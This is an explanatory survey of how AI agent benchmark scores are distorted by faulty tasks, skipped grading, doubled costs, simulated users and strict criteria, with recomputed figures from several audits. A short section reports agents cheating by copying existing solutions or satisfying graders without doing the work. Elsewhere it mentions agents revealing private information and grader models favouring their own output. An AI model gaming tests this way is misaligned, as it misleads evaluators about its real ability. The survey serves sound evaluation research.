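Automated audits are good for finding contradictions, such as an instruction to inspect a project's history with a program that isn't installed, but less reliable for judging whether an ambiguity is unfair. A competent programmer can often resolve a vague request by reading the surrounding code, so OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the code. This false-alarm rate is too high to justify deleting every flagged task automatically, but the flags can save a human reviewer a great deal of time. Tu and colleagues also leave the final decision to experts.

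### Why a correction can lower the score

Fixing OSWorld would raise agents' scores, but fixing other benchmarks has lowered them. In KernelBench, better tests lowered the share of programs that counted as correct by 31 points. Zhu and colleagues also repaired CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, where one faulty check had raised scores by 32.5 points. They found a second fault because agents in trial runs always passed one kind of task, which seemed implausible. Closing that shortcut reduced the success rate by another 10%.

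Audits that start from failures, such as OpenAI's first one and that by Dong and colleagues, can say little about undeserved successes.

Removing broken tasks has a different effect from repairing them. Wang and colleagues report that average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 when they left out the tasks with problems. But leaving out any group of tasks that agents usually fail raises the average. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, and auditors remove ten, of which it had passed two. Its score rises to 58 out of 90, or 64%. If the auditors repair the ten tasks instead, the agent has to be run on them again to find its new score, which would be 61% if it passed three of them and 67% if it passed nine.

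Even the exact number of wrong reference answers doesn't tell us which way a score should move. Zhu and colleagues work through an example with BIRD, in which a model translates questions into database queries. They take the share of wrong reference answers, e, to be 11.65%, and estimate the true success rate from the measured rate p as

true rate = e + (1 − 2e) × p

The formula changes the top system's score from 74.9% to 69.1% and the weakest system's from 6.3% to 16.5%. It pulls every score towards 50% because it assumes that the grade is exactly backwards on each task with a wrong reference answer and that systems pass these tasks as often as they pass other tasks.

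Neither assumption is very plausible. A weak system that fails to match a wrong reference answer has most likely given a different wrong answer, so it deserves no extra credit. A strong system should seldom match a wrong reference answer, because it would have to make the same mistake as the person who wrote it. If the top system matched none of the wrong reference answers and got all of those tasks right, its true score would be 74.9% + 11.65%, or about 87%. If it matched all of them, its true score would be about 63%. The formula is a useful warning about small differences in rank, but correcting a score requires fixing the reference answers and regrading the stored runs.

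A sound test can also be hard. Keren and colleagues used their solvability check to build a harder version of the τ²-Bench tasks. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 82% and 94% on the corrected original tasks and between 28% and 61% on the new ones. Part of the difference comes from simulated customers who are deliberately vaguer and less cooperative, which is realistic but makes the cause of a failure harder to identify.

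### Agents that cheat

Agents can satisfy some graders without doing the task, as in SWE-Lancer. Some agents have actually done this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied existing solutions instead of working them out.

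A weak grader can badly distort a ranking if some models cheat more readily than others. Suppose two models can each solve half the tasks in a benchmark without cheating. On the other half, one never cheats and the other cheats successfully 60% of the time. The first would score 50% and the second 80%, although they are equally good at the tasks.

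## Recomputing published scores and checking simulated users

A benchmark's published scores can be wrong even when its tasks are sound and its grading rule is correct, because the software that applies the rule to each run, stores the results and adds up the costs can have errors. Outsiders can check that software by recomputing the scores from stored records, without running an agent. Liu (2026) did this in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* for τ²-Bench and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), where Kapoor and colleagues compare models in different harnesses. Liu found four errors, all of which had produced believable numbers.

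### Runs that the grader skipped

HAL ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two harnesses, one written for this benchmark and a general one. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the general harness scored 13 points lower, and it did worse with eight of the nine models. A reader could conclude that the flexibility of a general agent makes it less accurate.

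In fact, the grader had scored only 51% of the runs in the general harness, compared with 98% in the other. τ-bench starts grading when a conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human colleague or when the simulated customer answers a message with a stop signal. Runs in the general harness often ended differently:

1. The agent did its work and sent the customer a closing message.
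2. The harness exited. The simulated customer usually didn't answer the message with the stop signal.
3. The grader never compared the databases, and the software stored a score of 0.

These runs had a median of nine actions, so they had not reached the step limit.

Liu graded the missing runs by replaying the agent's actions in the same environment and applying the benchmark's usual rule. With those runs graded, the general harness's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43, closing its overall gap with the purpose-built harness.

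| Model | Purpose-built harness | General harness, published | General harness, all runs graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
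| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The general harness still trails with seven of the nine models, though the gap is only one to three points for five of them. It ties overall because it leads by about ten points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model ran the tasks only once or twice, so the small differences mean little.

Most of the gain comes from tasks that only require looking something up. An agent passes these tasks if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that does nothing can also pass. On tasks that require a change to the database, the success rate rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. This smaller gain is better evidence of ability, because in all 23 newly passed runs the agent had made the required change itself and had been wrongly marked as failing.

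Counting the lookup runs as passes is still fair in a comparison, because the purpose-built harness had already received the same easy credit. But it doesn't show that the agent looked anything up. Regrading also doesn't fix the wrong answer keys that Princeton HAL lists, so I trust the corrected comparison more than the corrected score of 0.43.

### Doubled costs and the grader's own actions

HAL publishes the cost of each run so that readers can weigh accuracy against price. When a request to a model passed through two layers of software, HAL's logging tool recorded it once in each layer, and HAL counted both entries. This exactly doubled the reported cost in 70 of 134 runs and left it correct in 46. For example, Claude Opus 4.1's airline tasks in the purpose-built harness cost $74.99 at high reasoning effort, but the leaderboard listed $149.98. Because only some costs doubled, the cheaper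 of two agents can look more expensive.

Another error affects anyone who reads the records to find out why an agent failed. The grader works out the correct final database by running the reference actions through the same function that runs the agent's actions. That function adds each action to a list, and HAL stored the whole list as the agent's. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, but the record contained the complete correct sequence.

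These actions usually come at the end of a record, but sometimes the harness added the agent's closing message after them. Liu's first audit looked only at the end and missed 73 records with such a message.

### Old runs under a new grader

Benchmark builders improve their graders while older results stay on the leaderboard. Regrading the stored runs is supposed to make old and new scores comparable. Liu tried this with several versions of τ²-Bench and found that regrading can introduce new errors.

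In the banking tasks, the builders had fixed their grader and warned that scores would change. Liu found that no passes became failures, but the fix moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to joint fifth. In the airline tasks, a new version changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks without warning that old and new scores might not be comparable. Regrading 800 older runs turned some passes into failures and some failures into passes, changing 77 results in total and moving the models' scores by −7 to +2.5 points.

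The telecom tasks produced the most extreme result. Some runs have no simulated customer, and the regrading program identified these by the agent's name. Four files used a slightly different name, so the program rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed action that needed one of those tools failed. The program issued warnings but still printed a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 0.99 to 0.17. A companion file with the expected name kept its original score, which is good evidence that the name check was the cause.

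### Notes beside unchanged numbers

Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3. On October 7, the maintainers replied that they had reproduced all of them and added notes to the leaderboard. In the notes, they describe the general harness's airline scores as a lower bound and warn that some costs are too high. By November 3, the maintainers had not recalculated the costs or changed the archived records. An outside contributor had written a fix for the τ²-Bench name check, but the maintainers had not adopted it.

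Five weeks is a quick response, but a note on a web page won't reach someone who has already downloaded the records or copied the 13-point gap into a paper. Liu therefore proposes putting a list of known errors in the archive. Liu also suggests counting the cost of each request once, labelling each recorded action with who took it, and listing the grader's version beside each score. Anyone who regrades old runs should publish both the old and new results.

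Publishing the share of runs that the grader scored is the simplest proposal and probably the most useful. A reader who saw "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have known not to compare the harnesses yet.

Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards because many interactive tests also wait for a formal ending and log requests through several layers. This is plausible, but we can't tell how common the errors are from an audit of two leaderboards.

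### How a simulated user causes a failure

The skipped runs depended partly on whether the simulated customer sent a stop signal. A simulated user can also cause a failure more directly, by withholding information the agent needs. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), which tests agents on databases of health records, lists the errors that forced its researchers to repeat runs. In 41.8% of these errors, the simulated user left out a condition, and in 19.5% it ended the conversation too early. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often simulated users make mistakes.

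Simulated users also invent information. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) describes telecom tasks in which the customer operates a phone while the agent gives advice. One simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never used the tool that does this, so the phone stayed offline. Another said a picture message had gone through, although the last check had failed. An agent that believes such a report may stop looking for the fault or start looking in the wrong place.

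Other mistakes make the task easier. One customer opened the conversation by giving a name and phone number, although its instructions were to wait until the agent asked. Identifying the customer was part of the test, and the agent no longer had to do it.

### One agent, different customers

Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 with GPT-5.4 mini as the customer to 0.796 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The customer broke its instructions in 24.4% of the successful runs.

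The customers' most common mistake, revealing information too early, hardly affected the score. Runs with this mistake had a success rate about 4 points lower on average, but the difference had no consistent direction. When these runs succeeded, though, the agent had made about one fewer tool call, so it got the same score for less work. When the customer strayed from its goal, for example by accepting an outcome that its instructions ruled out, the success rate was 52 points lower. The agent's failure may explain part of this difference, since a customer may be more likely to give up or settle for less when the agent is already failing. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the criteria for judging the customers and applied them, and one author checked only a small sample.

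*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but smaller effect in τ-bench's retail tasks. GPT-4o, acting as the agent, had a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), another test of tool use, GPT-5.5's scores varied little between simulated users, with a standard deviation of about two points. The effect therefore depends on the test, and probably on how much the user has to do in it.

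Estimates of how often the simulated user causes failures differ even more. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed runs and attributed 40% of the failures to the simulated user alone. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), annotators found 4 runs out of 194 with a user error that could have made even a correct agent fail. *AppWorld-UL* reports 4 wrong replies out of 312.

These figures are percentages of different totals (failed runs, all runs and single replies). An error rate of 1.3% per reply would affect about 12% of conversations with ten replies. The criteria also differ, because a user can contribute to a failure that a better agent would have avoided. Even so, these differences in definition probably don't fully explain the gap between 40% of failures and 2% of runs. Newer simulators and more carefully written instructions may explain some of it.

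### Real people in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to replace the simulated customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. With people as customers, the agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of runs. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. People wrote short messages more often than GPT-4o did (29% of turns against 1%), and simulated customers tended to give more details at once.

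People also judged success very differently from the grader. They considered 70.6% of the runs with a score of 0 successful, and 33% of the runs with a score of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the runs that people considered successful may still have been real failures, because a customer can't see the database and may not know the policy. Someone who talks the agent into a forbidden refund, for example, would presumably leave satisfied. Still, disagreement this large is a good reason to inspect the failed runs.

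Seshadri and colleagues compared groups of people, using GPT-4o as the agent and 18 retail tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks that the agent never completed in five runs with a simulated customer to tasks that it always completed. They then calculated a calibration error:

E = Σ w_i × |h_i − s_i|, summed over the difficulty levels i

Here h_i is the success rate with people at level i, s_i is the rate with simulated customers, and w_i is the share of human runs at that level. An error of 0 would mean the two rates matched at every level.

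| Participants in the United States | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The success rate with simulated customers on these tasks was 50%, which matched the average for the Standard American English speakers but was about 11 points higher than the average for the other group. The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the difference was 19 points, though one of the two groups had only 22 people in that age range. Differences between young participants in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were smaller and could be due to chance.

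The calibration errors are probably too high. Tasks that fail all five runs do so partly by chance, so some would succeed in a second set of runs even with the same simulated customer. When Seshadri and colleagues reran the tasks after only telling the simulated customer to be less polite, 11 of the 18 changed difficulty level. But this problem affects both dialect groups, so it does not explain the gap between them.

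The cause of the gap is less clear. The agent used wrong values in its actions in 39.0% of tasks with African American Vernacular English speakers and 25.2% with Standard American English speakers. It may have misunderstood what they wrote, or they may have given it different details.

Human participants aren't a perfect standard either. They are acting out someone else's request and can forget a condition that a real customer would care about. Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62.2% of the failures in runs with human participants to the user alone. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which uses τ²-Bench, excluding failures caused by the user or the environment raised the success rate with people from 61% to 75%. If this meant dropping those runs from the total, nearly half of the failures were not the agent's. The higher rate better reflects the agent's ability, but an airline would still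 have to deal with confused customers.

### Multiplying three validities

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, tries to combine problems with tasks, simulated users and graders into one number. The paper gives each a value from 0 to 1 and proposes that

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is how well the tasks represent the intended ability, V₂ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and V₃ is how reliably the grader judges success. With values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the total would be at most 0.42. The intuition is reasonable, since several moderate problems can together make a score much less trustworthy. Caban calls the formula a conceptual model, not a proved theorem.

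Multiplying the values is justified if each one is the share of runs without a particular fault and the faults occur independently. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks are faulty and the grader makes mistakes on 20 of the 100. If the mistakes are independent of the faulty tasks, we would expect 64 tasks to have neither problem. But if the grader makes its mistakes on exactly the faulty tasks, 80 tasks have neither problem, which is more than the supposed maximum of 64. Such overlap seems likely, because an ambiguous instruction can confuse both the simulated user and the grader. For values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the share of runs without any fault could be anywhere from 25% to 70%.

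Caban argues that the product of the separate estimates remains an upper limit even when the same company's models write the tasks, play the users and judge the results, because shared biases make each estimate too high. Such biases are a reason to distrust the estimates, but they don't rule out overlapping faults.

The values Caban uses also measure quite different things:

| Benchmark | V₁ | V₂ | Source of V₁ |
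|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, Standard American English | 0.62 | 0.88 | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks |
| τ-bench retail, African American Vernacular English | 0.62 | 0.80 | The same |
| OSWorld | 0.72 | 1.00 | Outdated checks lowered a score on browser tasks by 28 points |
| SWE-bench | 0.59 | 1.00 | Extra tests changed 41% of leaderboard entries |
| WebArena | 0.97 | 1.00 | Lenient grading distorted scores by 1.4% to 5.2% |

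Neither the share of leaderboard entries nor the WebArena figure, which describes the grader, measures the share of valid tasks. The τ-bench figure of 0.62 comes from the wrong part of the benchmark. It should come from the retail tasks, where an agent that does nothing passes only 6%, so the same method would give 0.94.

Caban does not calculate a total for any of these benchmarks because V₃ is missing. The paper defines V₃ as agreement between raters, but most of these graders are fixed rules with no second rater. A rule that accepts any answer containing the word "Paris" is perfectly consistent but sometimes wrong. Caban is right not to invent a value. It seems more useful to report the known problems separately, as the graded share does for skipped runs, than to multiply them.

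### What benchmark papers disclose

Readers can look for such problems only if researchers report how they ran the test. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. The reports used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite.

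They then examined eight well-known papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced static tests, such as sets of exam questions. They scored how fully each paper described the benchmark's version, the harness (for agent benchmarks only), the model's settings, the cost and the types of failure, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of these. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66. AgentBench scored highest among the agent papers, at 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA scored 0.20. None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models, and only AgentBench fully counted its failures by type.

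The agent papers averaged 0.44 on the harness item, so leaving it out would lower their overall average slightly, to 0.36. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest the opposite, that the item pulls the agent average down.

A single auditor scored every paper once, and some of the scores are debatable. AgentBench got full marks for its model settings because it reported how the model selected words and that the model made one attempt per task. SWE-bench gave much the same information and got half marks. But changing three of the agent papers' scores by half a point would move their average by less than 0.04, so the gap between the groups doesn't depend on a few debatable scores. The gap may depend on the choice of papers, since twelve well-known papers are not a random sample. A low mark doesn't mean that the researchers ran their test badly.

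None of the five items covers the share of runs that the grader scored, so a paper could get full marks without revealing the kind of error that Liu found at HAL. Liu cites an audit of 50 code repositories for agent research, none of which reported how many runs had failed or been skipped.

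## Tests modelled on everyday and professional work

How well an agent plays a game of coloured cells might not predict how useful it would be in an office. Some researchers therefore test agents on tasks taken from real work and grade the results as an employer or customer would.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why benchmark scores can overstate how useful an agent is at work. Many benchmarks compare new models with older ones instead of with people. Most benchmarks contain only tasks that are easy to grade. Companies also sometimes train a model to do well on a particular benchmark.

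### Grading agents like employees

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested agents on tasks from its own work. In the first round, in October, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they expect of human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each earning 65% of the available credit on average.

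*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a second round of tests in November. None of the six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. As with travel plans, a model can earn a high partial score without fully succeeding at any task.

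On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference may partly explain why they relied on first attempts, since an agent that overrates its draft has little reason to revise it.

These tasks are hard to dismiss as artificial, and an experienced reader is unlikely to reject a good article over a missing full stop. But grading by hand is slow, so the samples are small. With 11 tasks, scoring 0 instead of 100 on one task lowers a model's average by nine points. Two tasks could therefore account for the whole 17-point gap on this test between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

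Expert standards are also partly unwritten. A new employee learns from colleagues what counts as a key finding or a good chart, while an agent has to infer it from the materials it receives. Checking whether the agent still fails after someone explains the standard would help show whether the failure reflects a limit of reasoning. Graders may also score work differently if they know which model produced it. Hiding the model's name helps, but graders who use these models every day may recognise the style.

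Another test of professional work ranks the two models differently. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though they call it bad at software engineering. Each ranking could be correct for the tasks in its own test.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

A company can also measure the work its staff already give to agents, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does for the company's researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks without human help when monitoring training runs, and 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

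The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the rate differed by 11 points between the two task lengths and by 54 points between the two kinds of work. Monitoring jobs may also be shorter, but a single figure such as METR's time horizon would not show a difference this large.

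Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, presents the 25% as a 75% failure rate. That seems too harsh, because a task can miss the target when a researcher had to make one small correction, even though the agent may have saved hours of work.

Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. If they learn what agents do well and delegate more of it, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same. If they respond to better agents by delegating harder work, the rate understates the improvement. OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), describes agents taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often, which favours the second explanation. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

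### A hundred everyday requests

The largest of these tests, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), has 100 tasks based on common types of request, which were identified by grouping more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants by similarity. A typical task has a 43-word request and a workspace of 188 files, including emails, calendars, receipts and chat logs, some of them outdated or contradictory. Four people besides its author reviewed each task. A language model grades the results of 90 tasks against lists of criteria, and a run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. Code grades the other ten.

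The November version covered 12 models in five harnesses, with 53,100 runs. By December, Koc and colleagues had expanded it to 19 models and 84,600 runs. GPT-6 Astra led both versions with an average of 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%.

In one task, a user named Zainab wants a restaurant for four people that evening. A saved web page lists one bistro as open, but a newer email says it is closed for a private party. A Thai restaurant has a free table, but at the wrong branch. One guest can't eat shellfish and another can't eat sesame, and Zainab has to be back online by 8:45. The right choice is an Indian restaurant where she already has a booking.

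Agents chose it in 828 of 846 runs, yet only 220 runs passed. Another 518 failed solely because the note didn't name all the required sources. Without that criterion, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%.

*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) attributes such failures to agents finding the right information but not carrying it through to the final answer. This is partly fair, because Zainab asked for the exact files behind the decision on budget and timing. But the grading rule requires five particular records, including the chat, the calendar and a list of past restaurant bills. An agent that used three files and names them has arguably done what she asked, but it still fails. Criteria about naming sources appear in 77 of the 100 tasks, so their strictness could affect the overall scores considerably.

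Other failures are easier to blame on the agent. In 40% of runs on a task about freight charges, agents broke a rule against recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or payment of June's charges along with May's. Across the benchmark, agents broke a safety criterion in 11% of the runs that met every correctness criterion, for example by revealing private information.

The grading model, GPT-6.1 Sol, makes mistakes too. Koc and colleagues had people judge 278 of its decisions without seeing its verdicts. The human judges agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, and one wrong fail is enough to fail a whole run. GPT-6.1 Sol also graded its own runs and ranked third among the models tested. The researchers balanced the sample by type of criterion and by verdict, but not by model, so the roughly 90% agreement doesn't rule out a bias towards its own runs. Epoch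 has found that models are biased towards their own output, so this is worth checking.

### Which model in which harness

These are the pass rates of the five highest-scoring models, averaged over three settings for reasoning effort:

| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
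| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.6% | 60.6% | 59.6% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 63.7% |

Among the 18 models tested in every harness, the choice of model affected scores much more than the choice of harness. The best and worst models in the same harness typically differed by 47.9 points, while the same model's scores in its best and worst harnesses typically differed by 8.3. But among the top five models, the gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses. This reversal is partly a result of the selection, because models picked for their high scores are bound to have similar scores.

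No harness was best for every model. Averaged over the 18 models, the harnesses all scored between 42% and 45%. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly five points higher than Fable 5.2 in OpenAI's Codex but nearly eight points lower in Anthropic's Claude Code. For these models, the standard deviation between repeats in the same harness was at most about three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the largest differences.

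Gemini 4 Carbon probably did the work about equally well in all five harnesses but more often delivered nothing in Pi and Claude Code. About 13% of its runs in those two failed every criterion, compared with about 1% or fewer in the other three. Koc and colleagues treat such a run as a sign that the agent delivered nothing. Without these runs, Gemini's pass rates in Pi and Claude Code rise to about 63% and 62%, in line with the other three. The published totals don't show whether the agent, the harness or the computers running the test caused these failures.

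Reasoning effort also changes the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 50.5% at the lowest setting to 66.4% at the highest, the best average of any model at any setting. Fable 5.2 rose only from 60.6% to 63.5%. Fable therefore led by about ten points at the lowest setting but trailed by about three at the highest, so a company's choice between them could depend on which setting it tested.

Even so, models with similar benchmark results can differ a lot on everyday tasks. Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index in October, but on ShellBench, Opus 5.5 averaged 47.0%, more than 15 points behind Astra. The ShellBench team used trial runs by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge whether tasks were difficult enough. This may have favoured tasks that Opus 5.5 fails, although Sol still finished near the top.

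### Failing sometimes and failing every time

Koc and colleagues ran each task three times for every combination of model, harness and effort. The results, as shares of these groups of three, follow from the rates they report:

| Result of three attempts | All models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all three | 26.5% | 48.8% |
| Passed one or two | 33.4% | 26.3% |
| Failed all three | 40.1% | 24.9% |

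GPT-6 Astra failed 37.5% of its runs. About two-thirds of those failures, or 24.9% of all its runs, were in groups where all three attempts failed. For all models together, the share of failures in such groups is 70%. If every attempt had the same 62.5% chance of success, Astra would have failed all three attempts in only about 5% of groups. Most failures therefore seem to depend more on the task than on bad luck in a particular run, as with GPT-5 on METR's software tasks.

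If the passes are genuine, mixed results are good evidence that the agent has the necessary ability and that the task can be completed. The results may vary because the agent opened different files or forgot to check a date in some runs. But Koc points out that the judge graded each run only once, so some of the variation may come from the judge. Grading the same output several times would separate the two sources, because any change in the verdict would have to come from the judge.

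Failure on every attempt suggests a fixed cause, which in the dinner task could be the grading rule. An agent that picks the right restaurant and names three files every time would fail all three attempts, and it would get the same score as an agent that picks the closed bistro every time.

Three attempts are also too few to show that an agent can't do a task. An agent with a 20% chance of success fails three times in a row with probability 0.8³, or 51%. With ten attempts, the probability of failing them all falls to 11%. Some of the groups in the bottom row must therefore be tasks that the agent can do occasionally.

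The difference matters most when an agent rarely fails. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 programming tasks for Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. With three runs per task, the one task it never solved accounts for three of its five failures. If that task had a faulty test, most of the model's failures would disappear.

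## How to find the cause of a failure

A few checks can usually show whether an agent keeps failing a task because it lacks an ability or because the test is faulty. They work best in order from least to most effort, because it makes sense to confirm that a failure happened before trying to explain it.

### Did the agent fail?

The first step is to confirm that the grader scored the run. A stored score of 0 can also mean that grading never began, as in the HAL runs that Liu regraded. If the records don't make this clear, one can replay the stored actions and check whether they produce the stored score. For HAL's airline tasks with at least two reference actions, replaying reproduced the stored score in only 70% of cases, and in 92% after Liu removed the actions that the grader had added.

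The next step is to confirm that the task can be done. The reference solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. These two trials miss many faults. In *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a language model built new test tasks in 1,451 rounds. The two trials rejected 349 candidates. A separate reviewing agent, which compared the instructions with the grading code, rejected 638 that had passed both trials. The fault it found most often was a shortcut that earned credit without the intended work. Published benchmarks probably have fewer such faults than a model's first drafts.

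A reference solution can also contain the same mistake as the grader. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes grading code that expected a fault indicator to register a current that would never reach it. The benchmark's own safeguards could not catch this error because it was in the code that defined the right answer, but comparing agents exposed it. A task is probably sound if agents fail it in different ways, and worth inspecting if they all fail in the same way. Identical failures don't prove that the task is wrong, though, because agents can share a weakness.

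The next step is to judge the outcome by hand, from the full record and preferably without seeing the grade. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a practical guide to writing agent tasks, suggests converting the agent's log into an alternative solution and stepping through it. This shows which check rejects the work. A sample of the passes also needs to be judged by hand, since false passes hide failures.

The last step is to repeat the run to see whether the failure recurs. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) collected 124 clear failures by small models that handled refunds and stock for a simulated shop. They gave each model two more attempts and kept a failure only if the model failed at least two of the three, which left 78. They then restarted each of those runs five times from just before its first irreversible action, without correcting anything. In 16 of them, the model succeeded more than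 once. That left 62 failures, half of the original set, that were stable enough to study, though stronger agents may behave differently.

### Changing one thing at a time

Reading the remaining failures suggests causes but can't confirm them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label based on a finished run cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They propose restoring the run at an intermediate step, changing only the suspected cause in its history, and letting the same agent continue.

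Reading failed runs can lead people to blame errors that did not cause the failures. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, hid an agent's tools behind a search function. Qwen3.6-35B found the tools but called them directly instead of through the required command, and the harness rejected at least one call in 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculations. These errors tripled the amount of text the model used, but its score stayed the same when the harness listed the tools openly.

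An agent may also succeed simply because it got another try. The fair measure is therefore

effect = success rate with the change − success rate after an unchanged restart

If an agent succeeds in four of five restarts with its memory restored and in one of five without it, the memory accounts for 60 percentage points of the 80% success rate.

Restarting a run from a saved state can itself introduce errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and let a fixed script continue from each. Restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. All the differences disappeared once the saved states included the position in the random sequence that decided when a tool failed, which had been left out. The final grades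 matched in every case, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

Editing the history also leaves the environment unchanged. If the agent has already booked the wrong flight, removing the mistake from the history does not cancel the booking.

| Change | If the agent recovers | If it still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Restore its memory | The harness dropped information, or the agent kept poor notes | It probably had the information but did not use it well |
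| Raise the step limit | It was making progress, but slowly | It was probably stuck or unable to recognise that it had finished |
| Accept any clear answer format | It had the answer but did not deliver it as required | The answer was wrong or missing |
| Simplify the tools | The interface was an obstacle, or the new tools did part of the work | The difficulty probably lies in choosing actions |
| Supply the plan | It could carry out the steps but had trouble finding them | It had trouble carrying them out, or could not follow this plan |
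| Shorten the task | Length caused errors to accumulate or information to get lost | One of the remaining steps is too hard, or the short version has the same flaw |

When a change doesn't fix a failure, that is weaker evidence than when it does, because a second obstacle may remain. It is no evidence at all if the change never took effect. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary commercial harnesses automatically summarized old history in only 2–5% of runs, so switching the summaries off could hardly have affected the results. They therefore used a smaller input limit in their own harness, where removing the summaries cut Qwen's score on browser tasks from 44% to about 5%, mostly because the history overflowed the limit.

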